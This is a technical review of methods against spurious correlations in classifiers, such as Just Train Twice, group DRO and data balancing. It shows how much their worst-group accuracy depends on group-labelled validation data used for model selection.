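# Why methods against spurious correlations still need group-labelled validation data

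## Groups, worst-group accuracy and what a validation set decides

A spurious correlation is an association between a label and a feature that does not define that label. A classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to assign inputs to classes, can get most of its answers right by using such a feature. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, a classifier can score well by recognising water, but it will then fail on a duck standing in a forest. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a medical case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays rather than signs of the disease.

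Some training methods against spurious correlations need a person to mark the misleading feature on every training example, which is expensive. Others train without these marks, but most still use marked examples in a validation set, a separate sample on which developers compare candidate models and pick one. It is an open question how much of these methods' success comes from using marked examples to pick the model.

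### Attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual notation. Each example has an input $x$, a class label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, a feature such as image background that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A prediction rule that relies on $a$ is a shortcut. Examples with the same class and attribute value form a group, $g = (y, a)$, and an example's group label is the annotation identifying its group. For instance, two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land are a minority group, which is a small group in which the spurious correlation does not hold. Annotators must choose which spurious attribute to consider before they can assign group labels.

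Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the model classifies correctly, so large groups dominate it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the notation of *NeuronTune* (2025), for a model $f$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_g),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $D_g$ holds the test examples of group $g$. A model with 99% accuracy on three groups and 40% on the fourth has a worst-group accuracy of 40%, however few examples the fourth contains.

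### The four standard benchmarks

Four datasets recur throughout the literature. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The paper also defined groups for two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA contains celebrity faces; the class is blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, classified by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because crowdworkers tended to use these words when writing contradictions. The fourth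 dataset is CivilComments, in the version that *WILDS* (2020) made standard. It contains online comments classed as toxic or not toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of training examples in each group. The table gives these counts, with the Waterbirds names corrected.

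| Benchmark | Class | Training examples, by spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Waterbird | 1,057 on water; 56 on land |
| | Landbird | 184 on water; 3,498 on land |
| CelebA (162,770) | Blond | 22,880 women; 1,387 men |
| | Not blond | 71,629 women; 66,874 men |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation; 11,158 with |
| | Entailment | 67,376 without negation; 1,521 with |
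| | Neutral | 66,630 without negation; 1,992 with |
| CivilComments (269,038) | Toxic | 17,784 mention an identity; 12,731 do not |
| | Not toxic | 90,337 mention an identity; 148,186 do not |

The correction is needed because Idrissi and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues, label the group of 56 as landbirds on water. Both papers swap the birds and the backgrounds together, and the error is easy to miss because the 95-to-5 split still comes out right. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the 56 as waterbirds on land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) also reports that waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, which matches 1,113 of 4,795. With the swapped names, the share would be 77%.

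The spurious correlations differ between datasets. In Waterbirds, land and water backgrounds both predict the type of bird well. In CelebA, only 2.0% of the men are blond, against 24.2% of the women, so knowing that a photo shows a man almost determines the hair-colour label, but knowing that it shows a woman does not. Non-blond women are the largest group. In MultiNLI, a negation word is a strong sign of contradiction (76.1% of the pairs that have one are contradictions, against 30.0% of the rest), but only about 7% of the pairs contain one.

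For CivilComments, the table uses a coarse attribute, whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, whereas *WILDS* scores models on 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity. These groups overlap, so a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to two of them. Versions of the dataset also vary in size. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 148,304 training comments.

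### Two training objectives

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. Sorting the sum by group shows where the trouble comes from:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

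Here $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land carry 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land carry 1.2%. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) attributes ERM's poor results on minority groups to the majority's greater influence. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks by ERM and measured average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and 41.1%.

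Their alternative is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which replaces the weighted sum by a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L_g(\theta).$$

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and scales the parameter update by that group's weight. It therefore needs a group label on every training example. The algorithm does not accommodate overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained group DRO for CivilComments on the four coarse groups and tested it on the sixteen overlapping ones.

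On CelebA, group DRO by itself did no better than ERM, and both ended at 41.1% on the worst group. A large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, the average and the maximum are also close to zero, so group DRO has little left to improve. It helped only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameter values, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM. After a single pass through the training data, it was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ERM. Even a method with a group label on every training image therefore depends on how strong the penalty is and when training stops, and someone has to choose both.

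### What the validation set decides

Penalty strength is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before training. So are the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into one update). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, typically after an epoch, one full pass through the data. Each combination of hyperparameters and checkpoint is a separate candidate. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations per method and trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, which gives up to 18,000 candidates per method, not counting repeat runs.

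Training accuracy cannot distinguish between these candidates when many of them reach 100%, and if developers chose by test accuracy, the test set would no longer give a fair estimate of the chosen model's performance. They therefore hold out a validation set, score every candidate on it and keep the best, a process called model selection. The choice depends on the score they use. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tries three scores: average accuracy, worst-class accuracy (the accuracy on the class where the model does worst) and worst-group accuracy. The first two need only class labels, but worst-group accuracy also needs a group label on every validation example.

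An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a developer has two checkpoints of a CelebA model and a validation set with the same group proportions as the training data.

| Group | Share of the data | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 97 | 92 |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 99 | 93 |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 88 | 91 |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 45 | 85 |
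| **Average accuracy** | | **96.1** | **92.2** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **45** | **85** |

Selecting by average accuracy keeps model A, which misclassifies more than half of the blond men, while selecting by worst-group accuracy keeps B. B is 40 points more accurate on blond men, but this adds only about a third of a point to its average, so a developer who watches the average will hardly notice the improvement. A loss of less than one point on non-blond women would cancel it out in the average. With real models, Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues measured large losses in worst-group accuracy when they selected by average accuracy.

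Selecting by worst-class accuracy would also choose B here, with 90.7 against 85.5 on the blond class. That result depends on B's accuracy on blond women, who make up 94% of the class. If B scored 85 on them instead of 91, A would have slightly higher worst-class accuracy, even though B would still be 40 points ahead on blond men.

The make-up of the validation set matters as much as the score. If the set had contained equal numbers from all four groups, average accuracy would have been about 82 for A and 90 for B, and the developer would have picked B without looking at group labels. However, balancing the set would have required group labels. Selecting by worst-group accuracy can also be unreliable, because the lowest-scoring group is often small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a search over many configurations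 can select a model that fits the few minority validation examples by coincidence and still relies on the shortcut.

### Where group labels enter

Group labels can enter an experiment at four points: training, last-layer retraining, model selection and final testing.

Labelling groups takes more work for the training set than for the validation set. Group DRO needs a group label for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images, and for CivilComments, annotators must mark every identity that each comment mentions.

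Last-layer retraining needs far fewer group labels. The final layer of a network is a linear rule that weighs the features the earlier layers have extracted. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues train a network by ERM without group labels, keep its features fixed, and refit only the final layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. DFR needs group labels to balance this set, so the labels affect the parameters of the finished model.

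In model selection, the developer uses group labels to choose among trained models, not to change their parameters. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Neither model uses group labels in training, but the developer tunes the procedure by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set.

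Final testing always requires group labels, because nobody can report a worst-group accuracy without knowing the groups.

When a paper describes a method as needing no group labels, it usually means none in training. Liu and colleagues specify "without Training Group Information" in their subtitle, and they write that JTT and similar methods still need group labels on the validation set to do well. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still selects the checkpoint of every method it compares by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to run without group annotations. This makes the comparison fair, but the results don't show how well any of the methods would work for a developer without group labels.

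More recent papers often sort methods by the labels they use, but the papers do not always agree on where a method belongs. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes DFR with JTT as methods supervised by validation group labels. *SAGE* (2026) classes DFR with group DRO, because DFR fits parameters to the validation labels. The second grouping is more informative, since using labels to choose among models is weaker supervision than using them to fit one. Yang and colleagues distinguish experiments with group labels in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. They report results for the last setting by default.

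*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) goes further by testing a variant of its method, POTER, that uses group labels only in the final test. POTER weights training examples with the help of a reference set. The standard version uses group labels to build that set and to select the model, and it reaches 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The variant uses the whole validation set as its reference, selects the model by average accuracy, and reaches 89.3%. The small loss is not very surprising, because the Waterbirds validation set divides each class evenly between the two backgrounds. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that resemble the test data.

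## Upweighting a first model's errors: the Just Train Twice experiments

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels during training. After a short period of training by ERM, a network has usually learned the shortcut, so it classifies most examples from the large groups correctly and gets many minority examples wrong. Its mistakes on the training set therefore roughly indicate which examples belong to minority groups. Liu and colleagues also measured how JTT and two related methods perform when the developer has no group labels for model selection either.

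### The two training stages

The developer first trains an identification model $\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}$ by ERM for $T$ epochs and collects the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

The developer then trains a new model on all the training data, giving the examples in $E$ a larger weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$:

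$$J(\theta, E) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\mathrm{up}} & \text{if } (x_i, y_i) \in E, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice this means repeating each example in the error set $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times and training by ERM on the enlarged set.

The number of epochs $T$ limits how much the identification model can learn. If it trained for long enough to fit every example, the error set would be empty and the second stage would be ordinary ERM. The best settings differed widely between benchmarks: $T = 60$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 100$ on Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 50$ on CelebA, and $T = 2$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 6$ on both text datasets. The developer also has to choose a learning rate, the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty and the epoch at which to stop the final model. Liu and colleagues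 chose all these settings using the final model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

### The make-up of the error set

After training, Liu and colleagues used the group labels on the training data to check which examples the identification model had got wrong. On Waterbirds, the error set contains 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (the recall for that group). Waterbirds on land make up 19.1% of the error set (the precision), compared with 1.2% of the training data. These percentages imply an error set of about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

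The paper also reports the factor by which each group is over-represented in the error set. Multiplying this factor by the group's share of the training data gives its approximate share of the error set, which we can use to estimate its share of the data after repetition with $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 100$.

| Waterbirds group | Share of training data | Over-representation in error set | Share of error set | Share after repetition |
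|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.92 times | 19% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 6.97 times | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.40 times | 53% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 times | 1% | 13% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect they end up there because waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating the error set raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to about 64%, so JTT changes the balance between classes as well as between groups.

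The change in class balance seems to help. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, which suggests that the proportions of the groups matter more than the particular images. They also used the true group labels to repeat only the examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%.

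The error sets for the other benchmarks are less selective. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set are blond women. On CivilComments, every toxic group appears at about 8.5 times its normal rate and every non-toxic group at less than a tenth of its normal rate, so the identification model has selected toxic comments largely regardless of which identity they mention. On MultiNLI, precision for the worst group is 2.2%, only about twice the group's share of the training data, and recall is 67.1%. Those figures imply an error set of roughly 61,000 sentence pairs, close to 30% of the training set.

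### CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two other methods that give more weight to difficult examples without using group labels in training. One is CVaR DRO, which minimizes a quantity called the conditional value at risk. It chooses weights $q_i$ that make the total loss as large as possible, subject to a cap on each weight:

$$J_{\mathrm{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1.$$

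The cap makes the maximum equal to the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is close to the size of the smallest group, this average is an upper bound on every group's loss, whatever the groups are.

CVaR DRO recomputes its set of high-loss examples at every step, whereas JTT fixes its error set once. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the CVaR set during training, and at some points the set included as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land. To test whether this instability does harm, Liu and colleagues made JTT recompute its error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, 86.8% every 30, 72.1% every 20 and 77.1% every 10. They retuned the hyperparameters each time, so the drop is not explained by poor settings carried over from standard JTT. They ran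 this test only on Waterbirds, and they leave open why accuracy dropped.

The other method is Learning from Failure (LfF). Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time, a biased network $f_B$ and a debiased network $f_D$. The biased network minimizes a generalized cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and $q$ is a hyperparameter, unrelated to the weights above. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy (CE) multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. Examples that the network already classifies with confidence therefore count for more, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The debiased network minimizes cross-entropy with the weight

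$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

which is close to 1 when the biased network does much worse on an example than the debiased one. The deliberate bias is essential. On a dataset of coloured digits where colour predicts the digit 99% of the time, LfF reached 74.0% on test images with colour and digit uncorrelated. It reached 49.9% when the first network used ordinary cross-entropy, about the same as standard training at 50.3%.

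### Results when group labels guide model selection

Liu and colleagues tuned every method they trained, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They took the group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues for every dataset except CivilComments. The worst-group test results follow.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
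| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but the figure varies widely across the four datasets: 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. It is lowest on MultiNLI, where the error set is the least selective. The CivilComments figure is weaker evidence for JTT than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues note, balancing the class labels there matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

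The numbers also changed between versions. An earlier abstract by Liu and colleagues reports that JTT closes 85% of the gap, while their conference slides report 73%. The slides list LfF at 70.6% on CelebA, not 77.2%, and CVaR DRO at 69.5% on Waterbirds, which is below ERM. JTT leads in both versions, but differences of a few points between the other methods are no larger than the changes in their own results from one version to the other.

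### Results when average accuracy guides model selection

Liu and colleagues then selected hyperparameters by average validation accuracy on the two image datasets. Worst-group test accuracy fell sharply for all three methods.

| Dataset and selection score | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, selected by worst group | 86.7% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds, selected by average | 62.5% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
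| CelebA, selected by worst group | 81.1% | 77.2% | 64.4% |
| CelebA, selected by average | 40.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |

JTT loses 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. LfF loses more, 33.9 and 52.8 points, although it was the stronger of the two alternatives when group labels were available for selection.

All six results under selection by average accuracy are lower than the ERM results of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, but the comparison is unfair because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM with group labels. Their comparison includes no ERM result selected by average accuracy. The closest substitute is the standard training that Sagawa and colleagues reported, which reached 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. JTT without group labels is 2.5 points better than that on Waterbirds and half a point worse on CelebA. When both were tuned with group labels, JTT beat ERM by 14.1 and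 33.9 points. The two papers trained their networks separately, so small differences mean little, but most of JTT's advantage appears to depend on the labelled validation set. Idrissi and colleagues fill the gap by tuning ERM and JTT in the same way.

LfF's 24.4% on CelebA may understate what the method can do. Nam and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of blond men and non-blond women, the two groups that contradict the hair-colour shortcut, and it classified 81.2% of them correctly, against 52.5% for ordinary training. Since accuracy on non-blond women cannot exceed 100%, accuracy on blond men must have been at least 62%. Nam and colleagues used a smaller network, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that good settings for LfF exist and that selection by average accuracy failed to find them.

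Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call removing it an important direction for research. They also note that developers must know about the spurious correlation to define the groups and label a validation set, which may be difficult in real applications. JTT did about as well with a tenth of the validation set, so the number of labels can be small, but they leave open whether such methods can work with wrongly defined groups or none at all.

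### Why selection by average accuracy picks poor models

JTT models with high worst-group accuracy have lower average accuracy than ERM. On CelebA, JTT's average accuracy is 88.0% when the model is selected by worst-group accuracy, compared with 95.6% for ERM. On Waterbirds, the averages are 93.3% and 97.3%. Selecting by average accuracy therefore favours a model that behaves like ERM.

How the average is computed also matters. The Waterbirds validation and test sets place half of each class on each background, but the reported averages weight the groups by their shares of the training data. With those weights, ERM's accuracies on the four groups (99.3%, 96.3%, 73.3% and 72.6%) do average to 97.3%, and waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the score. If Liu and colleagues weighted the validation average in the same way, accuracy on that group could barely affect it. An unweighted average would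 be more informative, which may partly explain why the POTER variant selected by average accuracy did so well on Waterbirds.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained a network by ERM on 70% of the Waterbirds training images and recorded its average validation accuracy and worst-group accuracy. From epoch 8 to epoch 150, average accuracy rose only from 97.1% to 97.2%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 60.2%. The checkpoint with the best average, 97.6% at epoch 131, had a worst-group accuracy of 55.6%. A difference of a tenth of a point in average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to worst-group accuracy.

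Liu and colleagues also found that selecting models by average accuracy typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs. Both make it easier for a network to fit every training example, and once the loss on the error set is close to zero, multiplying it by $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ has little effect. Group DRO has the same weakness. On Waterbirds, selecting by worst-group accuracy gave JTT the strongest of the three penalties tried and ERM the weakest.

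A weak penalty can harm JTT in the first stage too, because the identification model and the final model share a learning rate and penalty. An identification model that fits minority examples too quickly will leave them out of the error set. The choice of $T$ carries a similar risk. Liu and colleagues varied it from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and lower on either side. They attribute the decline to less informative error sets.

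### Whether JTT can do worse than ERM

Setting $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 1$ turns the second stage of JTT into ERM. Liu and colleagues conclude that JTT should do at least as well as ERM if the validation set is large enough. The argument is that a search over JTT's settings includes every ERM model, and adding more candidates cannot lower the best score. If $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ and $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{JTT}}$ are the sets of candidates and $S$ is the score on the validation set, then

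$$\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{ERM}} \subseteq \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{JTT}} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{JTT}}} S(f) \;\ge\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{ERM}}} S(f).$$

This guarantee applies only to the score $S$. If $S$ is worst-group accuracy, and the validation set has enough minority examples to measure it reliably, the result should carry over to worst-group accuracy on the test set. If $S$ is average accuracy, the guarantee protects against a lower average but not against lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose the best ERM model on CelebA averages 95.6% and classifies 47% of blond men correctly. A JTT model that averages 95.7% but classifies only 30% of them correctly would be selected instead, so the extra candidates would have made the outcome worse.

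The search must also include $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 1$. On the two text datasets, Liu and colleagues tried only 4, 5 and 6, so the guarantee did not apply there even with group labels. JTT still beat ERM on both datasets in their experiments.

### Reruns and copied results

In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues retrained JTT on Waterbirds with three values of $T$ and tuned it by worst-group accuracy. They counted how many of the 240 training images in the two minority groups were in the error set.

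| $T$ | Images in error set | From minority groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 397 | 107 | 67.5% |
| 40 | 268 | 115 | 86.9% |
| 60 | 238 | 110 | 86.7% |

The rerun supports two of the original findings. At $T = 60$, 46% of the error set comes from the minority groups, matching the proportion calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures. Accuracy also drops when $T$ is too small. The error set at $T = 20$ contains almost as many minority images as the error sets at other values of $T$, but about twice as many images from the large groups. Accuracy at this setting is 67.5%, below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues reported for ERM, even though Giannone and colleagues used group labels for tuning. A poor choice of $T$ can therefore cancel out JTT's advantage.

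The same paper also tests selection without group labels on a related method, Just Mix Once (JM1), which blends pairs of images from the same class, one from the error set and one from outside it. When selected by average accuracy, JM1 had worst-group accuracies of 72.9%, 83.0% and 82.2% at the three values of $T$, compared with 87.5% when group labels guided the first stage. This loss is much smaller than JTT's in the original experiments. But Giannone and colleagues had already changed how they mixed the images after an earlier version did worse than JTT on the worst group, so group labels may have influenced the design. They describe the result as preliminary, and it covers one dataset.

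Some apparent confirmations are copies of the original numbers. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on CelebA with and without group labels on the validation set. Its results without labels for CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT are 36.1%, 24.4% and 40.6%, the same values that Liu and colleagues published, but the average accuracies beside them belong to the models selected with group labels. The ERM result of 47.2% is also listed as needing no group labels, but it matches the model that Liu and colleagues tuned with them. Nguyen and colleagues also copied JTT's results, and their main comparison gives its CelebA accuracy as 88.1% instead of 81.1%.

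Only the MaskTune result in that CelebA comparison is new. MaskTune trains a network by ERM, hides the parts of each image that contributed most to the prediction, and trains for one more epoch on the masked images, forcing the network to use other features. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on CelebA without group labels in training or model selection, close to JTT's 81.1% with them. On Waterbirds they report 86.4%, against 80.8% for ERM, but they first removed images with several birds and corrected wrong class labels, so these results cannot be compared with JTT's. They also tried several thresholds for how much of an image to hide and kept the one that generally worked better. If worst-group results influenced that choice, MaskTune also depended on group labels.

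## Comparing methods under equal tuning: the data-balancing study

Liu and colleagues chose the ERM models for their two image datasets from only three combinations of learning rate and penalty. Idrissi and colleagues reran ERM, JTT and group DRO with a much wider search and added four simple methods that only balance the training data. They selected models both with and without group labels. In their experiments, JTT's lead over ERM almost disappeared, and every method lost at least ten points when they selected models by average accuracy.

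### Balancing by class and by group

Subsampling discards training examples until every class (SUBY) or every group (SUBG) is as small as the smallest one. The developer draws this subset once, before training. Reweighting keeps all the data but changes how often training draws each example. With $n_y$ and $n_g$ for the sizes of a class and a group, the probability of drawing example $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|\, n_{y_i}} \;\;\text{(by class, RWY)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|\, n_{g_i}} \;\;\text{(by group, RWG)}.$$

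Each batch then contains, on average, equal numbers of examples from every class or every group. SUBG and RWG need a group label on every training example, while SUBY and RWY need only class labels. The group counts for Waterbirds show what each method does to the data.

| Method | Images available for training | Waterbirds on land, share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | 1.2% |
| SUBY | 2,226 | 2.5% |
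| RWY | 4,795 | 2.5% |
| SUBG | 224 | 25% |
| RWG | 4,795 | 25% |

Balancing the classes leaves the spurious correlation in place. In Waterbirds, about 95% of waterbirds are still on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. Balancing the groups reduces its accuracy to 50%, which is chance. SUBG balances the groups by discarding more than 95% of the images in both Waterbirds and CelebA.

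### The search

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each of the seven methods on each of the four standard benchmarks. They drew these from three learning rates, five strengths of weight decay, and seven batch sizes for images or five for text. For JTT, they also drew from six values of $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ and two or three values of $T$. They trained every combination five times because the order of the data, the random subset and the initial weights of the final layer all affect the result. For the main comparison, they chose the combination and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

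Each method gets 50 trials, but some methods have many more hyperparameter combinations to search than others. On the image datasets, 50 trials can cover almost half of ERM's 105 possible combinations but less than 3% of JTT's 1,890. A wider search might therefore have helped JTT more than ERM, although a developer limited to a fixed number of trials would face the same difficulty.

### Results with group labels for selection

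The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| RWY | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| SUBY | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| RWG | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
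| SUBG | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

JTT beats ERM by an average of 0.6 points, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 16.2. Most of the difference comes from ERM, whose average is 12.2 points higher than in the earlier paper. JTT's average is 3.3 points lower.

JTT's small remaining lead comes entirely from CivilComments. RWY matches it there using only class labels, which fits the earlier finding that JTT's error set on this dataset consists mostly of toxic comments, regardless of which identity they mention. On CelebA, JTT is 4.1 points below ERM, but its standard deviation over the five runs is 7.7 points. The search did not include $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 1$, the setting that turns JTT into ERM, so JTT could score below ERM even on the validation set.

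MultiNLI gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Its three classes are almost the same size, so SUBY removes only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs and is nearly identical to ERM, yet it scores 2.7 points lower. JTT's average lead of 0.6 points is smaller than that gap, so it is no evidence that JTT is better.

Idrissi and colleagues also tested for statistically significant differences among methods that use group labels in training and, separately, among those that do not. The only significant differences were that SUBY was worse on CivilComments and group DRO was better on MultiNLI. With five runs per method, such a test can miss moderate differences, so it does not show that the other methods are equally good.

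They suggest that group DRO does well on MultiNLI because the shortcut there is weak. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier must learn other features, and full balancing discards a lot of data to fix a minor problem. SUBG keeps only 9,126 pairs. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2 and group DRO 81.3.

The study's explanation for SUBY, that random subsampling may leave out examples from the worst group, is less convincing. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the smallest group belongs to the rarer class, which SUBY keeps whole. SUBY does remove examples from minority groups in the larger class. On Waterbirds, it keeps about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

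### Two results for ERM on CelebA

Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for ERM on CelebA, while Idrissi and colleagues report 79.7%. Both fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Both also selected the model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so group labels cannot explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues searched three pairs of learning rate and penalty taken from Sagawa and colleagues, which did not include the best pair in the later study. Both searches used stochastic gradient descent, in which the product of learning rate and penalty determines how strongly each update shrinks the parameters.

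| Learning rate | Penalty | Product | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | Liu and colleagues' choice for ERM |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-6}$ | Also in their search |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ | Also in their search |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-5}$ | Idrissi and colleagues' best for ERM |

The best ERM setting in the later study therefore shrinks the parameters ten times as strongly as any setting in the earlier search, and a thousand times as strongly as the one Liu and colleagues selected. All five of the best ERM runs used a penalty of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. Training time probably mattered little, since the best model came from around epoch 40 and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs.

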